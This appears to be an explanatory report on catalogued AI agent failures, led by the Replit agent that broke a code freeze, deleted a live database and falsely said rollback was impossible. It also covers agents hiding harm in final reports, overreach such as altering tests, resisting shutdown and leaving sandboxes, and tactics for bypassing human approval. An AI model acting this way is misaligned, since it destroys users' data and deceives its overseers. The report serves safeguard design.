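# Documented failures of AI agents and which of them checks on actions can catch

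## What an agent's action is, and where safeguards can sit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool is any operation that ordinary software performs at the model's request, such as running a shell command, querying a database, sending an email or making a payment. A tool call counts as an action if it reads or changes something outside the model. Researchers and volunteers keep catalogues of agents' public failures, including deleted databases, leaked data, mistaken payments and invented company policies. People who build or buy safeguards use these catalogues to distinguish failures that happened through an action software could have stopped from those that need a different remedy.

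### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses. In July 2025 he was building an application for it on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from descriptions in plain English. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody may change the live system. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the standing instruction to the agent as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent still deleted the production database, which held the live data. SaaStr counted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the deletion as Incident 1152, dated 18 July 2025.

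Nobody had attacked the agent. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) points to its circumstances: the user had forbidden changes, the task appeared to call for altering the database, and the agent had production credentials, which gave it access to the live data. It had this access because, according to SaaStr, Replit used a single database for both development and the live application, which Lemkin had not realised.

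When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. The press repeated this widely, but a language model's account of its own motives is more generated text, and poor evidence of what happened inside the model. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database. He tried one and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

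Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X on 20 July. His post, which NDTV reproduces, called it "unacceptable", and he promised a refund and a postmortem. His confirmation establishes the deletion, but the public source for the false statement about rollback and the number of warnings is Lemkin, and the published accounts differ slightly. SaaStr says the eleven warnings in capital letters were about the freeze, while The Register quotes his remark about them right after a complaint about a database of 4,000 invented people.

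### One turn of an agent

An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes for developers who build on Claude. Agents from other vendors follow broadly the same pattern.

1. Text goes in. The application sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's messages, a description of each available tool, and whatever the agent has retrieved so far, such as files or web pages. A freeze that a user declares in the chat enters here, as words among other words.
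2. The model reasons. It generates text, which often includes some working-out that the user never sees.
3. The model proposes a tool call, consisting of a tool's name and a set of arguments: a database tool, say, and the command to run. Nothing outside the model has changed yet. In Anthropic's words, "The model never runs anything on its own."
4. Other code runs the call, with whatever permissions that code holds. On Replit the permissions extended to live data.
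5. A result returns. The application adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model, which may then propose another call. Empty query results would have reached Replit's model this way.
6. The agent reports to the user. Once the model requests no further tools, its last text goes to the person. The claim about rollback came out at this point.

The gap between steps 3 and 4 makes a check on actions possible, but developers can't always use it. Anthropic's own servers run some tools, including web search and a code sandbox, and the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's application receives any record of the call. A check in the application can log such a call but can rarely hold it back. Anyone who claims to check an agent's actions therefore has to say which tools the check covers and whose machine it runs on.

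### Four kinds of safeguard

An **action-level control**, or action check, is a safeguard that sits in that gap, outside the model. It inspects a proposed action and can allow it, block it, limit it or hold it for approval before it takes effect. For example, a rule can hold any command to delete a database table until a person agrees. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper from a company that develops such a layer, describes a control that bases its decision on the proposed action, the policy in force and the current state of the system. The software first rewrites each proposal into a standard form, so that the same email written two ways gets the same decision. It then permits the action, denies it or defers it to a person. If the check itself breaks down, the action does not run.

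Fatmi explicitly leaves out whether the agent's intention was right. An action check can use only the call and whatever facts someone has supplied about the environment. In the Replit case, the check's result would have depended on those facts, because if development and live data share one database, the text of a delete command does not show that the database contains customers' records.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a current example. In auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call made by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The Decoder reported, when the mode was still a preview, that Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier so that hostile text in a file or on a web page cannot manipulate it. This has a drawback, because tool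 results also show what sort of environment the agent is working in. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the classifier may let a risky action through when the user's intent is ambiguous or when context about the environment is missing.

An **output check** inspects the agent's messages before they reach the user's screen. One could have worked on the false rollback claim. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start documentation stated that a rollback also reverts database changes, so software that compared the agent's answer with that page could have flagged the answer before Lemkin read it. An action check could not have caught the claim, because the agent made it in a message to the user, not in a tool call. An output check needs a trustworthy reference to compare with, and it cannot prevent a deletion that the agent reports after the data are gone.

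A **content safeguard** judges whether material is harmful in itself, regardless of who receives it. For example, a filter might withhold instructions for making a nerve agent. It can check the input text, the output text, or both. Such a filter would not have caught either part of the Replit failure. Commands to delete records are routine in software development, and "rollback is not possible here" is harmless in most conversations. The damage depended on which database the command reached and on the statement being false, and a filter can't determine either from the material alone.

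**Model-internal safety** covers measures on the model itself, namely its training and the inspection of its reasoning or internal states. A developer might train a model on tasks with a freeze in force until it reliably stops and asks, or monitor the reasoning in step 2 for signs that it is setting aside an instruction. These measures can change what the model proposes, while the other safeguards act only on the proposal it has made. They also apply to false reports as much as to bad commands. But a well-trained model can still be wrong about its surroundings, and might delete a live database because it took it for a test copy. Training also only makes a model less likely to propose a bad action, whereas a block refuses the action. Fatmi argues against relying on better alignment or better prompts for this reason, since they act before the proposal reaches the system that executes it and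 cannot enforce a refusal there. He has a product to promote, but his point follows from where the code runs.

### Forms of action check

A UT Austin lecture on agent permissions reduces the design of an action check to deciding what the agent can access and when it must ask for permission. The common types of check address one or both of these decisions.

Allowlists and deny-lists name the calls that may run and the calls that may not. In Claude Code, for example, a user can block shell commands that begin with the delete command `rm` while leaving the shell available for everything else. The program checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and it applies the first rule that matches. One weakness of lists is that an agent often has several ways to do the same thing. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that the agent can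 reach a file through the built-in file tools or through a shell command, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

Scoped credentials give the agent access rights too narrow for the harmful act, so the database or payment system itself blocks it. Replit adopted this remedy. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read production data through a read-only copy but cannot modify the production database. When the user publishes a new version, however, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database still carry over to the production one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and asks the user to approve them first.

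Spending caps stop payments beyond a set amount per transaction or per day, whatever reason the agent gives for them.

Human approval holds selected actions until a person agrees to them. This adds judgement that a fixed rule lacks, but people who click through many prompts stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* says that in Anthropic's internal evaluations, auto mode's classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers did when they clicked through the prompts by hand. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but the result is believable because people often accept routine prompts, such as cookie banners, without reading them.

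A safeguard can record where each piece of data came from and apply rules based on that origin. For example, a rule could let the agent send a report to an address the user typed but not to one it found on a web page.

All of these forms of check work on calls that the agent makes, so they have nothing to refuse when the fault is a step the agent left out.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not an action check

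In many software companies, a code freeze means that the release system rejects changes. The freeze on Lemkin's Replit project consisted of sentences in the agent's input, and SaaStr says that the service's architecture made it impossible to enforce a true freeze. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July and, by his account in The Register, the agent broke it within seconds.

A rule in the prompt enters at step 1 and can affect an action only by changing what the model proposes at step 3. If the model proposes the forbidden call anyway, no separate code checks it before it reaches the database. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic calls a project's instruction file "context, not enforced configuration", whereas the program enforces permission settings whatever the model proposes. According to the same documentation, the model may follow an instruction less closely if it is vague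 or in a long file, and may choose arbitrarily between instructions that contradict each other. An instruction given only in conversation can also disappear when the program condenses a long session to save space. Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours with Replit's agent, by SaaStr's count, but nobody has shown that his instruction was lost this way.

The two kinds of safeguard differ in what happens when the model proposes the worst call available to it. A deny rule that matches the call still blocks it, and a read-only credential still prevents writes. An instruction in the prompt has already failed by then. Such instructions are still worth writing because they make bad proposals less likely, but they are only as strong as the model's training to follow them. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline, restating the rule did not prevent most of the harm.

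### Who assigns a failure to a safeguard

The Replit incident is one entry in a catalogue, but it includes several failures. An action check with the right facts could have stopped the deletion, and an output check could have caught the claim about rollback. It is harder to say which check would have caught the 4,000 invented people. The agent presumably wrote them through tool calls, which a check could inspect, but each call may have looked like the ordinary work of filling a table. If a catalogue files all this under "deleted production database", the incident looks like a clear case for action checks, whereas the same events filed under "agent deceived its user" would count in favour of output checks or better training.

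People who sort agent failures by which safeguard would have prevented them often have a stake in the result. Masad said that separating development from production would prevent such deletions "categorically", and SaaStr, the injured party, agreed that it would have prevented this one entirely. They are probably right, because the remedy directly addresses the cause, but they were judging a single case whose details they knew. A vendor that reports what share of several hundred failures its product addresses has to make that judgement for each one, mostly from news stories, and has an interest in the total. Compilers of catalogues tend to be more careful. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) treats agent failures as failures of whole systems, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and untrusted content, and states that the registry does not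 support estimates of how well controls work. This leaves open which documented failures belong to which safeguard, and who is entitled to decide.

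## What counts as a documented agent failure

Matching failures to safeguards requires a list of failures. Every later count depends on how the person compiling the list decides which events belong on it, what evidence is good enough, and when two reports describe the same event.

### From lead to record

Kumar and colleagues published the Agent Incident Registry (AIR) in September 2026. It holds 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They describe how they built the registry in enough detail for a reader to follow an event from first lead to finished record.

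Under their criteria, an event can qualify if a generative AI system or a physical autonomous machine acted, if the AI system was itself the target, if a person acted on its output, or if researchers put an agent through a limited security test. The event must also involve something specific to agents, such as tool use, document retrieval or delegated authority. The criteria exclude deepfakes, disputes over training data, audits of biased output, and most "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to break its rules) that result only in text.

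The compilers searched 17 channels, including existing incident databases, public registers of software vulnerabilities, disclosures by vendors and independent researchers, threat intelligence, academic demonstrations, and press, court and regulatory records. They found 602 candidates, many of which described the same events, since several newspapers and a database may all report something like the Replit deletion. To find duplicates, the compilers looked for shared identifiers, sources or quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles. A human curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging duplicates removed 115 candidates and left the 487 records.

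Each record covers one event, however many outlets reported it. A record can also cover a whole malware campaign or a coordinated security advisory, so the number of people affected varies greatly between records. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it share a record unless the attack has its own source and raises a separate question of harm.

The compilers required each record to have at least one supporting page that they could retrieve, and a verbatim quotation from it that establishes the event or the vulnerability. They preferred pages from the vendor, the researcher, a court or a regulator. Where the original source was unavailable, a secondary report could support a record at medium confidence, as it does for 30 of the 487. The compilers quarantine another 52 leads that had no retrievable support, excluding them from all statistics until a source turns up. The quotation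 rule stops an entry from resting on hearsay or a dead link, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim, not that the claim is true.

Each record has a permanent identifier. The Replit deletion, for example, is AIR-2025-0061. The compilers never reassign a number, and if they merge two records, the old number still works as an alias. Anyone who claims that a product would have stopped an incident can therefore cite its identifier, and readers can still look it up after the record is corrected.

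The compilers enter "unknown" where a public report omits a detail, and they don't treat the absence of any mention of a safeguard as evidence that there was none. The agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487 records. For 390 of them, the sources don't describe how any safeguard performed, so the registry can't show whether a check was missing or was present and failed. Anyone who uses those records to argue that an action check would have helped has to find out elsewhere which was the case, or assume it.

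One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person reviewed all 487 records. The reviewer could see the first set of labels, so the review could catch mistakes but could not show whether two people working independently would agree. Kumar and colleagues declare that their employer sells security products for agents. They planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the data.

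### Who acted, how it surfaced, and whether anyone suffered harm

News coverage tends to run these facts together, and AIR keeps them in separate fields.

The first field records who acted. In 380 records, the agent acted. In 69 the AI system was the target, in 36 a person acted on what it had produced, and in 2 someone only elicited a response from it. An agent that fetches a malicious resource without anyone clicking counts as having acted, because the fetch didn't depend on a human choice. The boundary is often unclear, and the compilers flag 113 records as debatable.

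The next field, the disclosure class, records how the event came to light. "In the wild" means that someone observed a real attack or attempt. "Safety failure" means that no adversary triggered the event, as in the Replit case. "Responsible disclosure" covers vulnerabilities in shipped products that were reported to or by the vendor, and "research demonstration" covers researcher-led work.

The last field records realized harm, which requires that a real party suffered a real consequence. A working attack on a live product does not count if nobody has documented a victim. EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is therefore listed as a demonstrated failure, although the paper about it describes it as a real-world exploit. Among the borderline cases, one research demonstration counts as realized harm because attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not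 consented.

| How the event surfaced | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

### Why 38% is not a failure rate

The 38% in the bottom row is the share of collected records that involve harm. It doesn't measure how often agents cause harm, or what share of all their failures hurt someone. A failure rate needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents carried out, and a collection of public reports has none. The 38% is an average over two classes in which nearly every record involves harm and two in which almost none does, so it depends mainly on how many of each the compilers found. Without any change in how safe agents are, the share would drop to 27% if security researchers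 disclosed another 200 vulnerabilities with no known victims.

A single publisher can visibly affect the share of records that involve realized harm. A generative system acted in 336 records, and 24% of these involve realized harm. One independent security site, Embrace The Red, is the first source for 75 of the 336, and none of those 75 has a documented victim. Kumar and colleagues found that the share with realized harm rises to 31% without that site and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

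For the same reason, those 336 records can't show whether human approval prevents harm. Real harm occurred in 54% of the cases with fully autonomous agents, but in only 8% of the 25 cases where a person had to approve consequential steps. However, 23 of those 25 are vulnerabilities or demonstrations, in which harm is rare whatever the design. The other two came from the field and both ended in harm, but two cases are far too few to judge approval either way.

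Aviation has long had this difficulty. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system that combines several people's safety reports about one event into a single incident, and it states that the collection cannot show how often incidents happen overall. Such collections are still useful to safety researchers because they show how things go wrong, and AIR can be used in the same way.

### What other catalogues admit

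The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups public reports into incidents involving AI of every kind. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository (AIAAIC) also includes controversies, and covers algorithms and automation that few people would call AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that groups news stories and covers both incidents and hazards, which are events that could lead to harm. According to Kumar and colleagues, none of these requires its compilers to record how an agent failed, though AIID has optional fields for autonomy and causes. Readers interested in agent failures have to search for them among the other entries.

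*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used two incident databases, AIAAIC and AIID, to study how agents fail the people who use or encounter them. (This is not the team that rebuilt the Replit deletion.) On 17 June 2026 AIAAIC held 2,249 entries and AIID 1,505. The researchers searched both for 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates they had 950 candidates, and they read the linked reports for each. They kept 695, after rejecting 135 because the subject was not an agent by their definition, 52 because the agent had caused no failure or harm, and 68 because the problem had not arisen between the agent and the people around it.

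They then drew a random sample of 280 entries that the search had excluded and found that 23 should have been included. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of those that qualified. They also define "agent" loosely, counting the Bing chatbot that declared its love to a journalist in 2023, even though that episode happened entirely in conversation.

AIID and AIAAIC share surprisingly little. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared the entries with "agent" in the title, 16 in AIID and 20 in AIAAIC, and found only six incidents in both. The usual measure of such overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct ones:

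6 ÷ (16 + 20 − 6) = 20%

The sample is small and depends on how editors word titles. But in the larger set, the researchers found just 29 duplicates between the repositories among 979 records, so anyone who consults only one repository will miss much of what the other holds.

Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate how many animals they have not caught. Their simplest formula would give a total of about 53 such incidents (16 × 20 ÷ 6). The formula assumes that the two samples are independent, but both repositories draw on the press. An event that no newspaper covered will be missing from both, so the true number could be far higher. Kumar and colleagues similarly note that duplicates among their 17 channels provide no information about events that nobody disclosed.

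Wang and colleagues use a much narrower rule for ROGUE-AI, the catalogue behind their rebuilt incidents. An event qualifies only if a language-model agent made a tool call that did harm or served an attacker at a victim's expense. The event must also have been first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The catalogue includes threat reports, vendors' own evaluations and attacks demonstrated on shipped products, but not failures of research prototypes. The rule would exclude the Bing conversation because of its date and because the chatbot only talked.

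Wang and colleagues kept 199 incidents after checking sources and excluding events in which the agent had not chosen the harmful action or which would require training a model to reproduce. Of these, 72 caused harm in the wild and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on a shipped product. The rest came from vendor evaluations (28) and threat reports (10). An attacker was involved in 88 of the 89 demonstrations but in only 10 of the 72 cases of harm in the wild. Someone who collects mainly demonstrations will therefore conclude that agents need protection from hostile text more than from their own ordinary mistakes, and someone who collects mainly harm in the wild will conclude the opposite. The percentage of failures that a safeguard "covers" also depends on which kinds of incidents were collected.

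Practitioners also keep lists. Oso, a company that sells authorization software, runs a register called "Agents Gone Rogue". Such software controls which operations a person or program may perform, so a list of agents that overstepped also helps Oso promote its product. The entries may still be accurate, and Kumar and colleagues have a comparable interest. But their paper, unlike Oso's register, states its criteria for including a record, so outsiders can check whether a given record meets them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a smaller collection of 44 incidents, which it scores for overreach and deception.

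### How often a record is wrong

Wang and colleagues started with 253 records and compared each with the most detailed source available, such as a company's postmortem, a vendor's confirmation, a security advisory or the victim's own account. They confirmed 168 as written. Another 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

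About three records in ten contained some error, but this is not an error rate for the press. A wrong date, for example, might have come from a newspaper or from the AI agents that gathered the reports. Other AI agents did most of the checking, and a person decided the cases where no agent could confirm a source. The comparison could also catch only mistakes that a better source contradicts. Of the 199 incidents the researchers kept, 29 rest on news stories alone, and an invented detail in those stories would probably go undetected if the company involved never commented.

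Most of the corrections would not affect the choice of safeguard, since a deletion in June calls for the same remedy as one in July. An error about who acted matters much more, because if a person deleted the files, no check on an agent's calls could have prevented it. In one of the two contradicted records, the contradiction is about who acted.

### The Swedish television season

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet published a story about *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on the channel TV4 on 22 November. Its unnamed sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished season, and that the agent had permanently deleted all of it. Several hundred days of work were lost. The Swedish news site Omni had a summary up that morning. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) attributed the claim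 to Aftonbladet's sources in the text, but the headline stated as fact that an AI agent had deleted the season. TV4 had confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and did not know of any AI involvement.

The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how TV4's account developed over the day. The show's press officer, Ludvig Ternstedt, said the production team had reported a technical fault. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment and referred questions to TV4. Later the channel's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said this was not a case of an AI agent acting independently. She added that most production companies now use AI and that the main problem was the failure of Mastiff's backup. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. The original footage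 had survived, but the editors had to start again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

Even TV4's own news desk at first repeated the AI claim, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, which relays a Euronews report. Lindqvist then told the desk that the claim was not true.

The denial spread less than the claim. Two days later, Infostart's *Az AI gondolt egyet, és törölt egy még be nem mutatott sorozatot* (2026) still stated in its headline that the AI had deleted an unaired series on a whim. The article drew on another Hungarian site, which drew on CyberNews, and it reported TV4's denial only near the end. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* hedged in its headline, but opened by stating as fact that an agent had deleted the edit and gave the broadcaster's finding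 further down. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) more sensibly used a question as its headline. At the other extreme, Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) stated TV4's denial as fact in its headline.

The edited season is gone and the backup failed, but the public can't check who or what issued the deletion. Tom's Hardware noted that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private. Aftonbladet's sources were anonymous, and TV4 commissioned the programme and has its own reasons to prefer one explanation. Lindqvist first said that no agent had acted independently, which would also be true if a person gave an agent too much access or told it to run the wrong command. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* interpreted her statement as not ruling AI out. The later announcement did rule it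 out, but no evidence was published.

Wang and colleagues classify the case as "contradicted", citing the Tom's Hardware article. "Disputed" would fit the evidence better, but they are right to keep it out of the confirmed incidents, since the only named people who have commented on it deny that an agent did it.

The case also shows that it matters when a compiler checks a story. On the morning of 14 October, the story could probably have passed a quotation rule like AIR's, at medium confidence, because there was a page to retrieve and a sentence to quote. By that evening, the entry would have needed a correction. Kumar and colleagues review their live registry every week for this sort of change. A compiler who never rechecks old entries will accumulate stories as they were first reported.

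### What never reaches a catalogue

An agent's failure is documented only if somebody notices it, traces it to the agent and makes it public. People notice a missing production database within minutes, but they may take months to spot a wrong figure in a spreadsheet or a folder that the agent shared too widely, and may then blame a colleague. Agents often don't mention the damage in their final message, so a user who relies on that message would not know there was a failure to report. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents and ran current models on them, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

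Some of the less dramatic failures appear in places where users file complaints. Wang and colleagues mention a study by Hasan and Biswas, who went through 16,586 issues about AI coding tools on the code-hosting site GitHub and identified 547 operational safety failures. AIR, which draws on 17 channels and almost five years of events, has 92 failures without an adversary across all types of agent. The two teams count differently, so the figures do not measure the gap exactly, but they suggest that press and security channels pick up a small part of what goes wrong in everyday use.

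Catalogues of failures also leave out the cases where a safeguard worked. If a deny rule blocks a command that would have wiped a database, no data is lost and there is no incident to report. If a check stops 99 bad commands out of 100, only the one it missed can enter the public record. Catalogues are therefore a poor basis for judging the checks companies already have, because they tend to make those checks look worse than they are.

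Events outside the English-speaking world are harder to find. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and knew of some foreign events only through AIID's English summaries. They did not record the language of sources or the country of events, so nobody can tell from AIR how large this gap is. News of the Swedish deletion spread abroad quickly, but that event involved a television show and a headline about a rogue machine. If an agent had paid the wrong invoices for a Swedish town council, probably only the local paper would have reported it, if at all.

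The lack of access to companies' logs is the biggest obstacle to matching failures with safeguards. Published accounts seldom name the model and its version, and they rarely reproduce the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool output that came just before the harmful action. Companies that do publish their failures raise their own incident counts. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected and OpenAI's in 50, compared with 22 for Google and 11 for Microsoft. The researchers think these numbers reflect the size and openness of each vendor's user base, and the two highest totals include failures from the companies' own evaluations, which outsiders would probably not have learned of otherwise.

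The missing tool output matters most for assessing action checks. Without it, a person compiling failures can usually establish that the agent ran the command, but has to guess what information a check would have had.

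## How catalogues sort failures by cause

Catalogues label failures in at least four ways: by the harm that followed, by whether an attacker took part, by which part of the system was faulty, and by what led the agent to the harmful action. People who match failures to safeguards usually start from these labels, but some of the labels have little bearing on which safeguard to choose.

A harm label such as "data loss" helps a company rank its risks, but the same loss can follow from an attacker's email, a mistyped file path or an ignored instruction, and each needs a different remedy. A label for whether an attacker was involved is more useful, because defences that look for hostile text can't help when nobody planted any. But an agent that deletes a database by mistake may issue the same command as one that was tricked into it, and a check on commands could stop both. A component label shows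 engineers what to repair. For example, if the software around the model loses error messages, a programmer can fix it. A label for the agent's decision is closest to what an action check examines, because the check receives the proposed call just after the model has chosen it.

### Root causes in ROGUE-AI

Wang and colleagues sort the 199 incidents in ROGUE-AI mainly by the agent's decision. They assign each incident one root cause, the reason the agent's action produced the harm.

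| Root cause | Why the agent's action did harm | All incidents (199) | Harm in the wild (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent chose the wrong place, recipient or quantity, such as a live database or an amount in the wrong unit | 25 | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | It took a drastic step that an organisation would normally make someone confirm, limit or narrow | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | It went beyond its assignment to reach its goal, for instance by altering tests, resisting shutdown or leaving a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) | 27 | 10 |
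| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 | 7 |
| Untrusted instruction | It obeyed text from an outside source, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output | 82 | 2 |
| Untrusted component | A tool, package or other add-on was malicious, or changed after someone had approved it | 21 | – |
| Fabrication | It stated something false and someone relied on it | 6 | – |
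| Failure escalation | Its attempt to recover from an error grew into the harm | 2 | – |
| Manipulation | A person or another agent talked it into the action | 1 | – |

The four causes without a figure in the last column together account for the remaining nine incidents. The labelling guide also has values for failures of the vendor's own infrastructure and for agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, but Wang and colleagues leave both kinds out of the 199.

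Coding agents account for 21 of the 25 wrong-target incidents. In one, Claude Code ran a command that destroys everything in a cloud configuration. The command was legitimate, but Claude Code ran it on the wrong environment and removed the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data.

Labellers may use "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fits and the agent did roughly what someone had asked. In one example, a group of coding agents uploaded internal screenshots to public code repositories under employees' accounts. The definition already assumes that a confirmation or limit was missing, so citing these 27 incidents as evidence for action checks is partly circular. The label also doesn't imply that software could have recognised the action as drastic. Uploading an image is routine for a coding agent, and a check would have had to detect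 that the repository was public and the image was internal.

Of the 27 cases of goal overreach, 21 took place in the environments where AI companies test their own models. Only six happened elsewhere, but ten did harm in the wild, so at least four of the cases in test environments did real harm.

### Demonstrated attacks and ordinary accidents

Untrusted instruction, better known as prompt injection, is the most common cause in the catalogue, with 82 cases, but it accounts for only two of the 72 incidents with harm in the wild. Most of the cases are attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, where 76 of the 89 attacks were prompt injections. According to Wang and colleagues, the agents in the 62 incidents in the wild that had no attacker were doing their assigned tasks and missed an ordinary hazard. In one incident in the wild, an assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source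 agent framework, deleted more than 200 emails. Its user had told it only to suggest deletions, but it lost that instruction when it condensed a long session.

The harms differ too. Of the 76 demonstrated injections, 44 disclosed data and 27 changed systems without authorization. Of the 72 incidents in the wild, 32 involved lost data and only 10 involved disclosure.

Part of this contrast probably comes from what people notice, since stealing a file by copying it leaves the original in place. Vendors also fix many demonstrated weaknesses before any victim is known. The two recorded cases are therefore a poor estimate of how many injections have succeeded. Across the whole catalogue, incidents without an attacker grew faster, from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Some of that growth may reflect wider use of agents or more reporting.

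### How far to trust the labels

Two language models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, independently labelled each incident using the same guide. A third model, GPT-5.6-luna, settled the 134 incidents on which they disagreed. In 22 instances all three models gave different values for a label, and one of the researchers decided.

Wang and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

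κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two labellers agreed least on whether a decision by the agent caused the harm (kappa 0.65) and most on who the adversary was (0.88), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The first question matters a great deal for action checks, because if the agent made no decision, it may have made no call for a check to refuse.

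GPT-5.6-luna later relabelled the 72 in-the-wild incidents without seeing the existing labels. Its labels matched the existing ones for 66 incidents on whether there was an attacker (κ = 0.68) and for 55 on the root cause (κ = 0.70). The κ values are close even though the counts differ because κ corrects for chance agreement, which is high for the attacker label. Most of these incidents have no attacker, so two labellers who guessed at random in the same proportions would agree on that label roughly three times in four.

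Relabelling changed the root cause in 17 of the 72 incidents, almost a quarter. Wrong target leads unchecked authority by only two incidents, so their order is uncertain. The finding that prompt injection is rare in the wild is much more reliable, since only six incidents got a different label for whether an attacker was involved. One of the researchers also read 30 incidents from the catalogue and agreed with the adversary and root cause labels in every one, though this is weaker evidence if the researcher could see the labels.

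Many incidents have several causes, and the labellers choose the one closest to the agent's decision. If an unclear request leads an agent to delete the wrong database, for instance, they label the incident "wrong target". This rule makes labelling more consistent, and it suits questions about action checks because it focuses on the moment just before the agent acts. However, it discards earlier causes. If the agent also had a credential that was too broad, someone who counts only the final labels won't see that a narrower credential would have prevented the loss.

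### Lists built around attacks

Microsoft published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. Its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, started from failures in its tests of Microsoft's agents, then refined the list with other Microsoft teams and interviewed outside practitioners. The taxonomy separates security failures, in which a system loses confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which harm users or society. For example, it is a safety failure when an agent gives some users worse service without being told to. The taxonomy also separates novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing ones, such as bias, that matter more once an agent can act. Both divisions help a company decide what to test and who should handle it, but neither describes why the agent chose its action.

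The June 2026 revision, which Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* summarises, draws on twelve months of red-team work against deployed agents. It adds seven categories:

- compromise of the plugins, tools and prompt templates that an agent depends on
- instructions that look like part of the task but redirect the agent's goal
- false claims of identity or permission between agents
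- visual tricks against agents that operate a screen
- misleading material planted early in a session
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of the agent's internal design

These all give an attacker an opening, which reflects the team's job of attacking systems, and none obviously covers an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy with no attacker involved.

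The revision's most relevant finding for action checks is that the weakness testers exploited most consistently was the ability to bypass human approval. They wore people down with repeated requests, took advantage of systems that ask for approval only some of the time, and split a harmful operation into steps that each seemed too minor to review. An approval requirement alone therefore does not show that a failure would have been prevented.

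OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, developed its list for AI agents with more than 100 experts and practitioners, and the list then went through peer review. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced codes for the risks and matched many of them to incidents. ASI01 to ASI08 cover hijacked goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, compromised supply chains, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, and errors that cascade through connected systems.

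ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, covers cases where an agent's confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it more broadly as using people's excessive trust to manipulate them or extract sensitive data. If an employee believes the agent and personally makes a payment at the bank, the agent makes no payment call for a check to block. If the agent proposes the payment and the employee approves it, the check has held the call as designed, but the employee it relied on to judge the payment has been deceived. A spending cap could still limit the loss in this second case.

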